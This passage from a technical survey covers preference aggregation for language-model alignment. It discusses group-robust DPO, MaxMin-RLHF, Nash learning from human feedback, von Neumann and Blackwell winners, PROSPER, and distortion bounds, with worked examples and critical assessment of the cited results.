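Ramesh and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium if the policy is log-linear. A log-linear policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ is the trainable parameters. Training only the last layer of a language model gives a policy of this form. The loss is then convex in θ and linear in the weights α, so a standard minimax theorem applies. At the equilibrium, changing only the policy cannot lower the weighted loss, and changing only the weights cannot raise it.

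The proof assumes a reference policy that gives all responses equal probability. This is unrealistic for a language model, but the proof doesn't depend on it, because any other reference policy only adds a constant inside σ, which leaves the loss convex.

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is nonnegative, convex in θ, at most B_ℓ, and unable to change faster than B_∇ times the distance moved. The parameters must lie in a convex set and have length at most B_θ. With K groups, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

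2 · √(10 · (N / min N_g) · (B_θ² B_∇² + K B_ℓ² ln K) / T).

After T steps, the excess shrinks as 1/√T, but the bound is much larger when one group is small. If the smaller of two groups supplies 1 percent of the comparisons instead of half, reaching the same bound takes 50 times as many steps. Sampling the groups equally often removes this dependence on group size, but Ramesh and colleagues kept the version above because they found it the most numerically stable.

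The theorem applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the algorithm returns those from the last step. The theorem also covers only loss on the training data, so a policy trained on few comparisons from a group may fit them well and still predict the group's other choices badly. If developers train the whole network, the loss is no longer convex and the theorem doesn't apply.

### The global-opinion experiment

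Ramesh and colleagues tested the idea on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used Gemma-2B and data from five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was that country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random.

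Ramesh and colleagues trained the model with a variant of the method based on identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO can keep widening the margin between the chosen and rejected responses without limit, while IPO penalizes the squared distance from a fixed margin, 1/(2β). Over five runs, group-robust IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than ordinary IPO. The paper shows these results in plots, without exact figures.

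During training, the robust method shifted weight to groups 2 and 5, which the model predicted worst before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the method was then not simply protecting a small group. Simulations with 300 comparisons also suggest this. When two groups differed only in size, weighting each group inversely to its size did nearly as well as the robust method, but when one group was also harder to learn, the robust method did clearly better.

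The survey test is weaker evidence about disagreement. It used each country's most common answer for everyone there, which removed the disagreement within countries, and naming the country let the model answer differently for each. A tenth of the questions were held out for testing, about 31 of them for China. At 70 percent accuracy, a single run on 31 questions would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

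### When the weights matter

The policy sees which group a prompt comes from, so a sufficiently flexible policy can treat the same prompt from Egypt and from Japan as two unrelated questions. It can then minimize each group's loss separately, which also minimizes the largest loss, whatever the weights. Ramesh and colleagues show in their proofs that the usual formula, π_ref(y | x_g) · exp(r(x_g, y)/β) / Z(x_g), solves the worst-group problem as well as the ordinary one.

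The weights therefore affect the result only when the groups compete. This can happen when they share parameters in a network that cannot fit them all, or when training stops before every group's loss reaches its minimum. Both are normal in practice. In these cases, the method divides the model's limited capacity and training time among the groups, which is a different problem from finding a compromise between groups that want opposite things.

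### Why the largest loss can mislead

A group's lowest possible loss also depends on how much its members disagree. Suppose everyone in two groups sees the same pair of responses. In group 1, 90 percent choose R1, and in group 2, 60 percent do. Even a policy that predicts these rates perfectly has a loss of 0.325 for group 1 and 0.673 for group 2. Group 2 looks worse served, although its loss is already as low as it can be.

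Because the weights accumulate, this gap keeps moving weight to group 2. If the weights start equal and η_α = 0.01, group 2 typically has 97 percent of the weight after 1,000 steps. This only slows learning for group 1 if the policy is fully flexible, but it changes the outcome if the groups share parameters. The table shows the outcome when the network can learn only one choice probability for both groups.

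| What training minimizes | Probability of R1 | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 75% | 0.398 | 0.727 |
| Largest loss | 60% | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Largest excess over the group's floor | 76% | 0.389 | 0.737 |

Minimizing the largest loss fits group 2 perfectly and ignores group 1's much stronger preference. Compared with minimizing the average, it raises group 1's loss by 0.154 and lowers group 2's by 0.054. IPO's squared loss has the same problem. The lowest possible loss for each group is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing R1, so group 2's lowest possible loss is 2.7 times as high as group 1's.

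If the data contain each pair only once, a large network can memorize individual choices and bring even a noisy group's training loss close to zero. The group weights then stop changing, even though the policy has learned noise.

The last row of the table uses a remedy proposed by Agarwal and Zhang in 2022, which subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) adopts it for groups with different medical tests on record, and notes that comparing absolute losses is informative only if the groups' lowest achievable losses are equal. Estimating the lowest achievable loss usually requires training a separate model for each group, which is least reliable for the small groups that most need protection. Even a correct estimate of the excess loss measures how well the policy predicts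 a group's choices, not how much the group benefits. Guarantees about welfare, the subject of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), need a different approach.

### Keeping average performance

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group can hurt the average, and that their method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They propose a compromise:

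(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g + χ · max L_g,

where L_g is group g's DPO loss, μ_g are fixed weights and χ is between 0 and 1. With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, every group keeps at least 10 percent of the total weight and none gets more than 60 percent. In the example above, χ = 0.5 gives R1 a probability of 67.5 percent, halfway between the average and worst-group solutions. This limits the damage from the loss floor without removing it, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

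*APPA* (2026) makes a similar objection to MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on only the worst-off group at each step and discards the rest. APPA gives every group some weight at every step, without collecting all the groups' data in one place, and reports better results for both the average and the worst group. *TPO* (2026) extends worst-group training to comparisons unlike those in the training data, using a three-level version of DPO.

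### Small minorities

A method can protect the worst-off group only if it can estimate that group's preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) show that MaxMin-RLHF does badly when that group supplies few comparisons, because each reward model is trained only on its own group's data. Their alternative builds every group's reward from K shared components, with separate weights for each group, much as Park and colleagues do for individual annotators.

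They tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 and on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The groups' preferences overlapped by design. For reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mix of positive sentiment and brevity. For math, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

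| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training for the worst group with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 in mathematics, so better reward estimates could raise both methods' scores considerably. Sharing components between groups helped most when the minority was smallest. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF outperformed the sharing method once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because the shared components fit the minority less closely than a reward of its own. MaxMin-RLHF's score fell when the minority grew from 1 to 5 percent, which suggests that results vary considerably between training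 runs.

The theory is weaker than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in each group's reward shrinks with the total amount of data, regardless of how much comes from that group. This cannot be true for a group with no comparisons, because the data contain no information about its weights. It also conflicts with Park and colleagues' proof that part of the error must depend on each person's own answers.

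According to a second lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most evenly over responses. This would be the reward version of the loss floor, with the group with the weakest preferences always counting as worst off. As stated, however, the lemma has the zero-point problem. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged, but the group may no longer have the lowest reward. The paper's estimate of how much data the worst-group goal requires relies on this lemma.

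### Avoiding retraining

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, reduce the cost of worst-group training by reusing policies that developers have already trained for each group or objective. Their method, mixing preference optimization, multiplies the policies together as MOD does, but it also finds the weights:

π(y | x) ∝ Π π_k(y | x)^λ_k, where λ minimizes the average of log Σ_y Π π_k(y | x)^λ_k over prompts.

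This follows from three steps:

1. Replace each reward with β log(π_k / π_ref), the implicit reward of its policy. This fixes the zero point, which Wang and colleagues stress is necessary because otherwise a reward that is lower than the others for every response would decide the outcome alone.
2. Write the smallest of the expected rewards as a minimum over weighted averages of them. A minimax theorem then allows the weights to be chosen after the policy has been optimized for them.
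3. For any fixed weights, the best policy is the product above, and its value is β times the average of log Σ_y Π π_k^λ_k. The remaining task is to choose the weights that make this value smallest.

With these rewards, the goal for each group k simplifies to −β · KL(π ‖ π_k), the negative of the alignment gap from the start of this section. The method therefore minimizes the largest gap rather than just a difference in raw reward. For the two groups that choose R1 90 and 60 percent of the time, with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the resulting policy chooses R1 77 percent of the time, close to the excess-loss solution. Disagreement within a group doesn't widen its gap, because a policy that matches the group's own has a gap of zero.

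The algorithm finds the weights by sampling responses from the reference policy, estimating the gradient and multiplying each weight by an exponential factor, much as group-robust DPO does. The printed algorithm omits a division by π_ref that is in the paper's formula for the goal, so the reference policy's frequent responses count too heavily.

Wang and colleagues combined three Qwen 2.5-7B policies, trained with DPO to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The table shows each method's lowest win rate against the reference model across the three qualities, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

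| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing preference optimization | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Rewarded soups, equal weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

With β = 0.1, every method did worse than the reference model on at least one quality, so keeping the reference model would have given a better minimum. With β = 0.5, only the new method beat the reference model on all three qualities. MaxMin-RLHF trained on public reward models, while the DPO policies learned from comparisons, so any gap between their results could reflect the training signal as well as the algorithm.

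Finding the weights took about 2.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 10 hours for a MaxMin-RLHF training run. The 2.5 hours exclude training the three policies, and the combined model must keep all three in memory. Adding another group requires training a new policy and searching for the weights again.

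## When no reward is assumed

Methods that protect the worst-served group compare rewards or DPO losses, so they assume that a reward explains each group's choices. People's choices don't always fit a reward. Developers can instead use win rates, which are defined for any preferences, so methods built on them don't have to assume a reward.

### Preference cycles

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses:

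- Group 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Group 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Group 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Two-thirds of people hold each of these preferences. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

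Everyone in the example has consistent preferences. Each group could have its own reward, so a developer who kept the group labels could still use the earlier methods. But no single reward fits the pooled population's preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is always 2 to 1.

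*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, a reward can match the majority's choice on every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains the percentages. If 73 percent choose A over B and 73 percent choose B over C, the model requires 88 percent to choose A over C. If only 60 percent do, there is still no cycle, but the model cannot match all three percentages.

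The same paper proves that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, given at least three annotators whose rankings follow the Luce model, a version of Bradley–Terry for full rankings. This is weaker evidence of lasting disagreement than it sounds, because the Luce model gives all annotators the same underlying reward, so the cycles come from chance differences between them. If enough annotators ranked a fixed set of responses, the cycles would mostly disappear.

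### The von Neumann winner

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, but a mixture of responses can still avoid losing. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′, averaged over prompts and people. A von Neumann winner is a policy π with P(π ≻ π′) ≥ ½ for every policy π′. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery.

In the example, the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time. Against an opponent that always gives A, it ties when it gives A, wins one-third of the time when it gives B and wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C, so its average win rate is ½. Its average is the same against an opponent that always gives B or always gives C. A policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

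A von Neumann winner exists for any finite set of responses. In a game where two players choose from the same set of policies and their win rates add up to 1, neither has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the highest win rate a player can guarantee is exactly ½, and a policy that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner.

The mixture also changes gradually with the population. If group 1 has 34 percent of people and the others have 33 percent each, the von Neumann winner gives A and C 34 percent of the time each and B 32 percent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley–Terry reward with no limits on its form ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, a rule known as the Borda count. A has a slight lead under this rule, so a policy trained on this reward without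 a KL penalty gives A every time, and it would give B every time if group 2 were the largest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a similar example to argue that a mixture like the von Neumann winner represents a diverse population better.

However, the von Neumann winner does not protect minorities. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the von Neumann winner gives that response every time. For example, if 51 percent of people always choose R1 and 49 percent always choose R2, it never gives R2. It mixes responses only when the leading ones tie or form a cycle.

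### Nash learning from human feedback

To find such a policy, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* first trains a preference model instead of a reward model. A reward model scores one response at a time, so its scores depend on which other responses were in the data. A preference model takes the two responses being compared as input, which largely avoids this problem.

Training then repeats four steps:

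1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from an opponent policy.
2. Ask the preference model for the probability that the first response wins.
3. Use that probability as the reward in a reinforcement learning step, with a KL penalty.
4. Update the opponent.

In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. In Nash-MD, the paper's main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, made by multiplying powers of their probabilities. A variant uses an approximate average of past policies as the opponent.

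With the KL penalty, each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy. The game then has exactly one equilibrium π*, which satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β).

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Constrained preference optimization used the win rate against a fixed policy, and that win rate cannot reveal a cycle in the preferences.

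The same penalty strength β also has a different effect here. In the first section's example, 73 percent of annotators always chose R1, and a policy trained on a fitted reward with β = 0.1 gave R1 more than 99.99 percent of the time. The Nash equilibrium with the same β gives R1 about 91 percent of the time. This is because win rates can differ by at most 1, so the same β restrains the policy more, not because Nash learning is fairer. With β = 0.01, the Nash equilibrium also almost never gives R2.

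### Does the last policy converge?

Learning an equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward because the opponent keeps changing. In the cycle, a policy that leans towards A shifts to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, then back to A, which beats B. It can circle the equilibrium forever while only the average of its past versions gets closer. Keeping every past version of a language model is impractical, so researchers want guarantees that the last version converges.

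Nash-MD guarantees that the last policy's distance from the penalized equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, provided that training can adjust each response's probability separately. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either guarantee convergence only for the average policy or add a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

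In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, without a KL penalty, the last policy's error eventually falls by a constant factor per step. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This condition fails when a language model can produce nonsense that loses to any sensible answer, because an equilibrium gives such responses zero probability.

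Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to practice by studying policies with shared parameters, as in neural networks. They show that simple self-play is equivalent to an online version of IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. The last policy from self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. Adding a second penalty on the distance from an earlier policy makes it converge even when the KL penalty is weak. Both convergence results assume that a small gradient means the policy is nearly optimal, which nobody has shown for large networks.

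The amount of data also matters when people compare new responses during training. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a choice depends on how the two responses' features interact, so it can represent cyclic preferences. It proves that the policy's total shortfall from equilibrium over T rounds can grow as slowly as (log T)², so the average shortfall per round shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. The proof assumes that the features are known and that the data cover them well. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the theory of online Nash learning as limited.

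Even a policy at equilibrium may fail some people. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that the average win rate can be the same for a response that some people love and others hate as for one that nearly everyone accepts. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Self-play still finds the equilibrium, because adding a constant to every outcome changes the risk measure by that same constant. In their experiments, safety improved without a significant drop in the average win rate.

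### Guarantees for several parties

The convergence results apply when the population is treated as a single source of preferences. Zhong and colleagues instead use comparisons labeled by party, and they prove guarantees both with and without assuming a reward.

With rewards, their method is cautious about limited data. It fits a reward for each party and works out which other rewards the data could also support. It then scores each policy by the lowest welfare that any of those rewards would imply, and picks the policy with the highest score. For the product of the parties' rewards, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

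M · C · √(r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn)).

Here M is the number of parties, n the number of comparisons from each, d the number of known features, r the number of shared features that determine everyone's rewards, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C is smaller when the comparisons cover the relevant responses better. The same rate holds for the sum and the minimum, although the sum needs less coverage. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can improve on order M · C · √(r/n) in the worst case, so with enough parties their bound is within a factor of about √r of the best possible.

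The second term under the root comes from learning the shared features and is divided among the parties. Learning each party's reward separately would give an error of order √(d/n). Ignoring constants, with 4,096 features and r = 10, sharing gives a better bound only when there are more than about 850 parties. The theorem therefore gives little information about the benefit of sharing for a few large groups, although Mukherjee and colleagues found a benefit in experiments with two groups.

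Without rewards, Zhong and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner:

1. For each prompt and pair of responses, calculate each party's margin, the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. Average the margins, counting every party equally.
2. Subtract an allowance for error, based on the party with the fewest comparisons of that pair.
3. Find the mixture of responses with the highest guaranteed margin against any opponent.

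With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's margin against any opponent is no lower than −ε, where

ε = 8A · log(4MSA²/δ) · √(C/n),

A is the number of possible responses and S is the number of prompts. The coverage requirement, measured by the constant C, is now stricter because the data must include comparisons between the winner's responses and every possible alternative.

The bound is very loose. Suppose there are one prompt, three parties and the three responses in the cycle, with data spread evenly over all pairs. To guarantee a win rate of at least 45 percent with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 10 million comparisons from each party. The error allowances in step 2 imply that about 28,000 would be enough. Neither figure applies to language models, which have far too many possible responses to tabulate.

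Zhong and colleagues also prove that the mixture rarely gives a response that every party considers worse than some alternative. The maximum probability of such a response shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The result requires each party's preferences to be transitive (free of cycles). If all parties shared the same cycle, they would consider every response worse than some other, so the policy could not avoid giving such a response.

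If the parties do have Bradley–Terry rewards, the von Neumann winner maximizes the sum of their rewards when there are one or two parties, but it may not when there are three. Suppose two parties each prefer A to B by 2 points and the third prefers B to A by 5. B has the higher total reward, but A wins 59 percent of the pooled comparisons and is therefore the von Neumann winner.

### The Blackwell winner

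Averaging the parties' margins is linear aggregation applied to win rates instead of rewards. Developers can combine objectives the same way, by taking a weighted sum of the win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness and finding the von Neumann winner of the result. They still have to choose the weights, as they do with rewards.

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) let developers state the win rates they want. In their example, 60 percent of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one overall, so the comfortable policy is the von Neumann winner. Yet a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either one, perhaps because the mixture is both comfortable enough and fast enough. A single overall win rate for each pair cannot predict this, because it implies that a mixture is no better than the better of its parts.

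Let P(π, π′) be the vector of π's win rates against π′, with one entry for each objective. The developer chooses a target set W of acceptable vectors. A Blackwell winner is a policy that minimizes its worst distance from this set:

min over π, max over π′, of distance(P(π, π′), W).

If the distance is zero, the policy meets the target whatever the opponent does. With one objective and a target of at least ½, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

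The target set expresses the trade-off the developer will accept. One of Bhatia and colleagues' examples requires a win rate of at least 40 percent on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30 percent on each and the two to add up to at least 90 percent. They prove that every weighted sum of win rates can be reproduced by some target set, but that for some target sets no choice of weights singles out the Blackwell winner.

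To learn a Blackwell winner, developers can estimate every win rate from data and solve the problem as if the estimates were exact. The problem is a convex optimization problem if the target set is convex. Suppose there are d responses and k objectives, and distance is measured by the largest shortfall on any objective. Achieving an error of at most ε then takes on the order of d²k/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. Bhatia and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a target of at least ½ on every objective, so no method can do much better in general.

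The formula includes the factor d²k because every pair of responses has its own win rate on each objective, and without a reward, the win rate of one pair can't be used to infer that of another. For five responses, two objectives and an error of 0.05, the formula gives 20,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 responses, it gives 800 million. Developers of language models therefore need a preference model that generalizes between responses, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors of such a model.

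Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies and five criteria, including predictability and collision risk. Fifty people compared the policies. Policy C was the von Neumann winner overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets they had chosen before collecting the data, and showed the resulting mixtures to 41 people.

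The results depended heavily on the target. In one comparison, 71 percent of people preferred policy C to the mixture. Only 34 percent preferred it to the other mixture, which came from a target favoring less aggressive driving and fewer collisions. The p-value for the second comparison was 0.03, but correcting for having tried two mixtures would raise it to about 0.06.

### Why the order of play matters

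With a single objective, the minimax theorem guarantees a policy a win rate of ½ whether it commits first or responds to a known opponent. The order can matter when there are several objectives.

Suppose A always beats B on objective 1, B always beats A on objective 2, and identical responses tie. If the policy gives A with probability a and the opponent gives A with probability b, the policy's win rates are

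½ + (a − b)/2 on objective 1 and ½ − (a − b)/2 on objective 2.

A policy with access to b can set a = b and win half the time on each objective. Its lower win rate cannot exceed one half, because the two win rates always add up to 1.

If the policy has to commit first, the opponent can lower the policy's win rate on objective 1 to a/2 by always giving A, or its win rate on objective 2 to (1 − a)/2 by always giving B. The policy's best choice is a = ½, which guarantees a win rate of only 0.25 on the worse objective.

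A deployed model commits first, so a target of ½ on both objectives is out of reach here. Two minimum win rates are achievable together only if they add up to at most ½. If a developer asks for 0.3 on objective 1 and 0.2 on objective 2, the policy must give A 60 percent of the time. (Blackwell's strategy from the projection method avoids this limit only because it adjusts to past rounds and judges the average.)

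The example also shows why self-play is not enough. Every policy wins exactly half the time on every objective against a copy of itself, so a policy that always gives A appears as balanced as an even split. Playing it against an opponent that always gives B exposes its weakness. Training therefore has to search for the opponent and the objective that reveal that weakness.

### How PROSPER avoids training an opponent

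Training a second language model as the opponent would be expensive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, avoid this with a method called PROSPER. They look for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over w and π′, of E[Σ wₖ(x) · Pₖ(π ≻ π′ | x) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

Here Pₖ is the win rate on objective k, and the weights w can differ between prompts. The policy is chosen first, and the opponent and weights are then chosen as the worst case for that policy. Unlike in earlier methods, the KL penalty applies to the opponent, keeping it close to the reference policy. The trained policy has no KL penalty.

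The problem becomes simpler in three steps.

1. *Solve for the opponent.* If all the weight is on objective k, the opponent's best policy is proportional to π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(−Pₖ(π ≻ y′ | x)/β). It favors responses that the trained policy rarely beats. Because this is a formula, nobody has to train the opponent.
2. *Find the worst objective.* Substituting the formula gives the policy a value on each objective, Vₖ(π | x) = −β log E[exp(−Pₖ(π ≻ y′ | x)/β)], where y′ comes from the reference policy. For each prompt, putting all the weight on one objective is at least as harmful as any mixture of weights, so the algorithm only has to find the objective with the lowest value.
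3. *Improve the policy on that objective.* Each response z gets a score g(z), its average win rate against reference responses on the worst objective. Responses that the current policy struggles to beat count more in this average.

The remaining task is to raise the probability of responses with high scores. PROSPER does this by regression. It samples z from the current policy π_t and z′ from the reference policy, then fits the next policy π by minimizing the squared difference between

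(1/η) · [log(π(z | x)/π_t(z | x)) − log(π(z′ | x)/π_t(z′ | x))] and g(z) − g(z′),

where η is a step size. If η = 1 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, the target is to raise the log-odds of z over z′ by 0.3, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. The algorithm then samples new responses and finds the worst objective again.

β determines how strong the opponent is. In the example with A and B, suppose the reference policy and the trained policy both give each response half the time. With β = 0.1, the opponent on objective 1 gives A more than 99 percent of the time, and the trained policy wins 25 percent of the time. With β = 1, the opponent gives A only 62 percent of the time, and the trained policy wins 44 percent. As β grows further, the opponent approaches the reference policy, and the method loses its protection against cycles. Even with a small β, the opponent cannot use a response that the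 reference policy never gives.

For each prompt, PROSPER averages over the responses before combining the objectives. A policy therefore cannot make up for poor harmlessness on one prompt with good harmlessness on another. PROSPER does not require each response to be balanced, however, so a policy can still split evenly between two extreme responses to the same prompt.

### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

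Let V(π) be the policy's value on its worst objective, averaged over prompts, and let π* be the policy with the highest V. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 states that after T rounds at least one of the policies produced, π̂, satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ O(√(1/T) + √(Cε)).

Here ε bounds the average squared error of the regression in every round, and C is the largest ratio of any response's probability under π* to its probability under the reference policy. More rounds reduce only the first term. If π* gives some response 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, C is at least 1,000 and the factor √C is at least about 32.

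The guarantee doesn't require rewards or transitive preferences, but it does have other conditions:

- *A convex set of policies.* As with weighted sums, a network of fixed size may not meet this condition.
- *Accurate regression.* The network must match the exact scores g closely in every round. In practice the algorithm estimates them from samples, so sampling error adds to ε.
- *Bounded updates.* The proof assumes that the fitted updates never exceed a fixed size.
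- *A uniform starting policy.* The proof starts from a policy that gives every response equal probability, while the algorithm starts from the reference policy. This is easy to repair, because the same argument works with log C in place of the logarithm of the number of responses.

The theorem also doesn't identify which of the T policies is the good one. A developer would have to estimate V for each, and these estimates would have their own errors.

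### PROSPER in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts from real conversations. Another language model had written a checklist for each prompt, and each item served as an objective. A language-model judge, Qwen3-14B, made the comparisons instead of people.

The judge's preferences often formed cycles when it compared enough responses to the same prompt. Asking it about one checklist item at a time made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

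The table shows scores on two benchmarks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. RLCF, an existing method, adds up checklist scores using weights chosen by a language model. Of the two simplified versions of PROSPER, one uses a single overall verdict per comparison and the other uses the reference policy as a fixed opponent.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
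|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER raised the Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2, but the gain shrank to 1.9 points after a correction for style. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the answers' style. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the version with one overall verdict scored slightly higher than full PROSPER, so separate objectives did not help there. The order reversed with the 3B model, where full PROSPER scored 20.9 and the overall-verdict version scored 7.4.

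RLCF's score of 17.2 comes from Zhang and colleagues' own implementation. The model released by RLCF's developers scored 28.1, which is closer to PROSPER's score but still well below it.

Some other abilities declined a little. PROSPER's score fell from 71.2 to 69.5 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 68.4 to 66.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The average over all five tests fell from 72.6 to 71.7, while the version with a fixed opponent averaged 72.3.

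In comparisons on 500 held-out prompts, PROSPER beat the original model about three-quarters of the time and RLCF about two-thirds of the time. The judge was the same model that had supplied the training feedback, so these results mainly show that training optimized what that judge prefers. The results also average over all the checklist items, and Zhang and colleagues did not report the win rate on each prompt's worst item, which PROSPER is designed to raise.

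## How much user welfare comparisons can guarantee

A policy can win most comparisons and still serve people badly on average. As the section on collecting comparisons showed, a vote reveals little about how strongly someone prefers a response, so a method that maximizes win rates may favor many people who barely care over a few who care a great deal.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can reduce user welfare. They assume that each user assigns every response x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, but utilities can differ arbitrarily between users. Here β measures how sharply choices follow utilities, not the strength of the KL penalty. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73 percent of the time if β = 1 and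 98 percent of the time if β = 4.

Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

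Suppose β = 4 and there are two responses, A and B. A minority of 30 percent of users value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 70 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.25. Minority users choose A 98 percent of the time, while majority users choose B 73 percent of the time. B still wins 52 percent of all comparisons, so both Nash learning and RLHF always output B if they aren't regularized toward a reference policy.

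A's average utility is 0.30 and B's is 0.175, so the distortion is 1.71. More votes of the same kind would only confirm that B wins.

The zero-point problem affects this ratio too. Adding 0.5 to every utility leaves the votes unchanged but lowers the ratio to 0.8/0.675, or 1.19. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if a utility of zero represents a response worth nothing to the user.

### Bounds for Nash learning, RLHF and DPO

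The bounds of Gölz and colleagues depend on the quantity

D(β) = (β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

It is about 1.08 when β = 1, about 2.07 when β = 4, and close to β/2 for large β. The table compares policies that can choose any response with policies that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
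| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D(β)², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |

Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Gölz and colleagues suggest that users might pick their least favorite response over their favorite about 1 percent of the time, which implies β = 4.6 and a distortion of at most 2.34. The result also holds when Nash learning uses a KL penalty instead of a KL limit, if its policy is compared only with policies that are no further from the reference policy.

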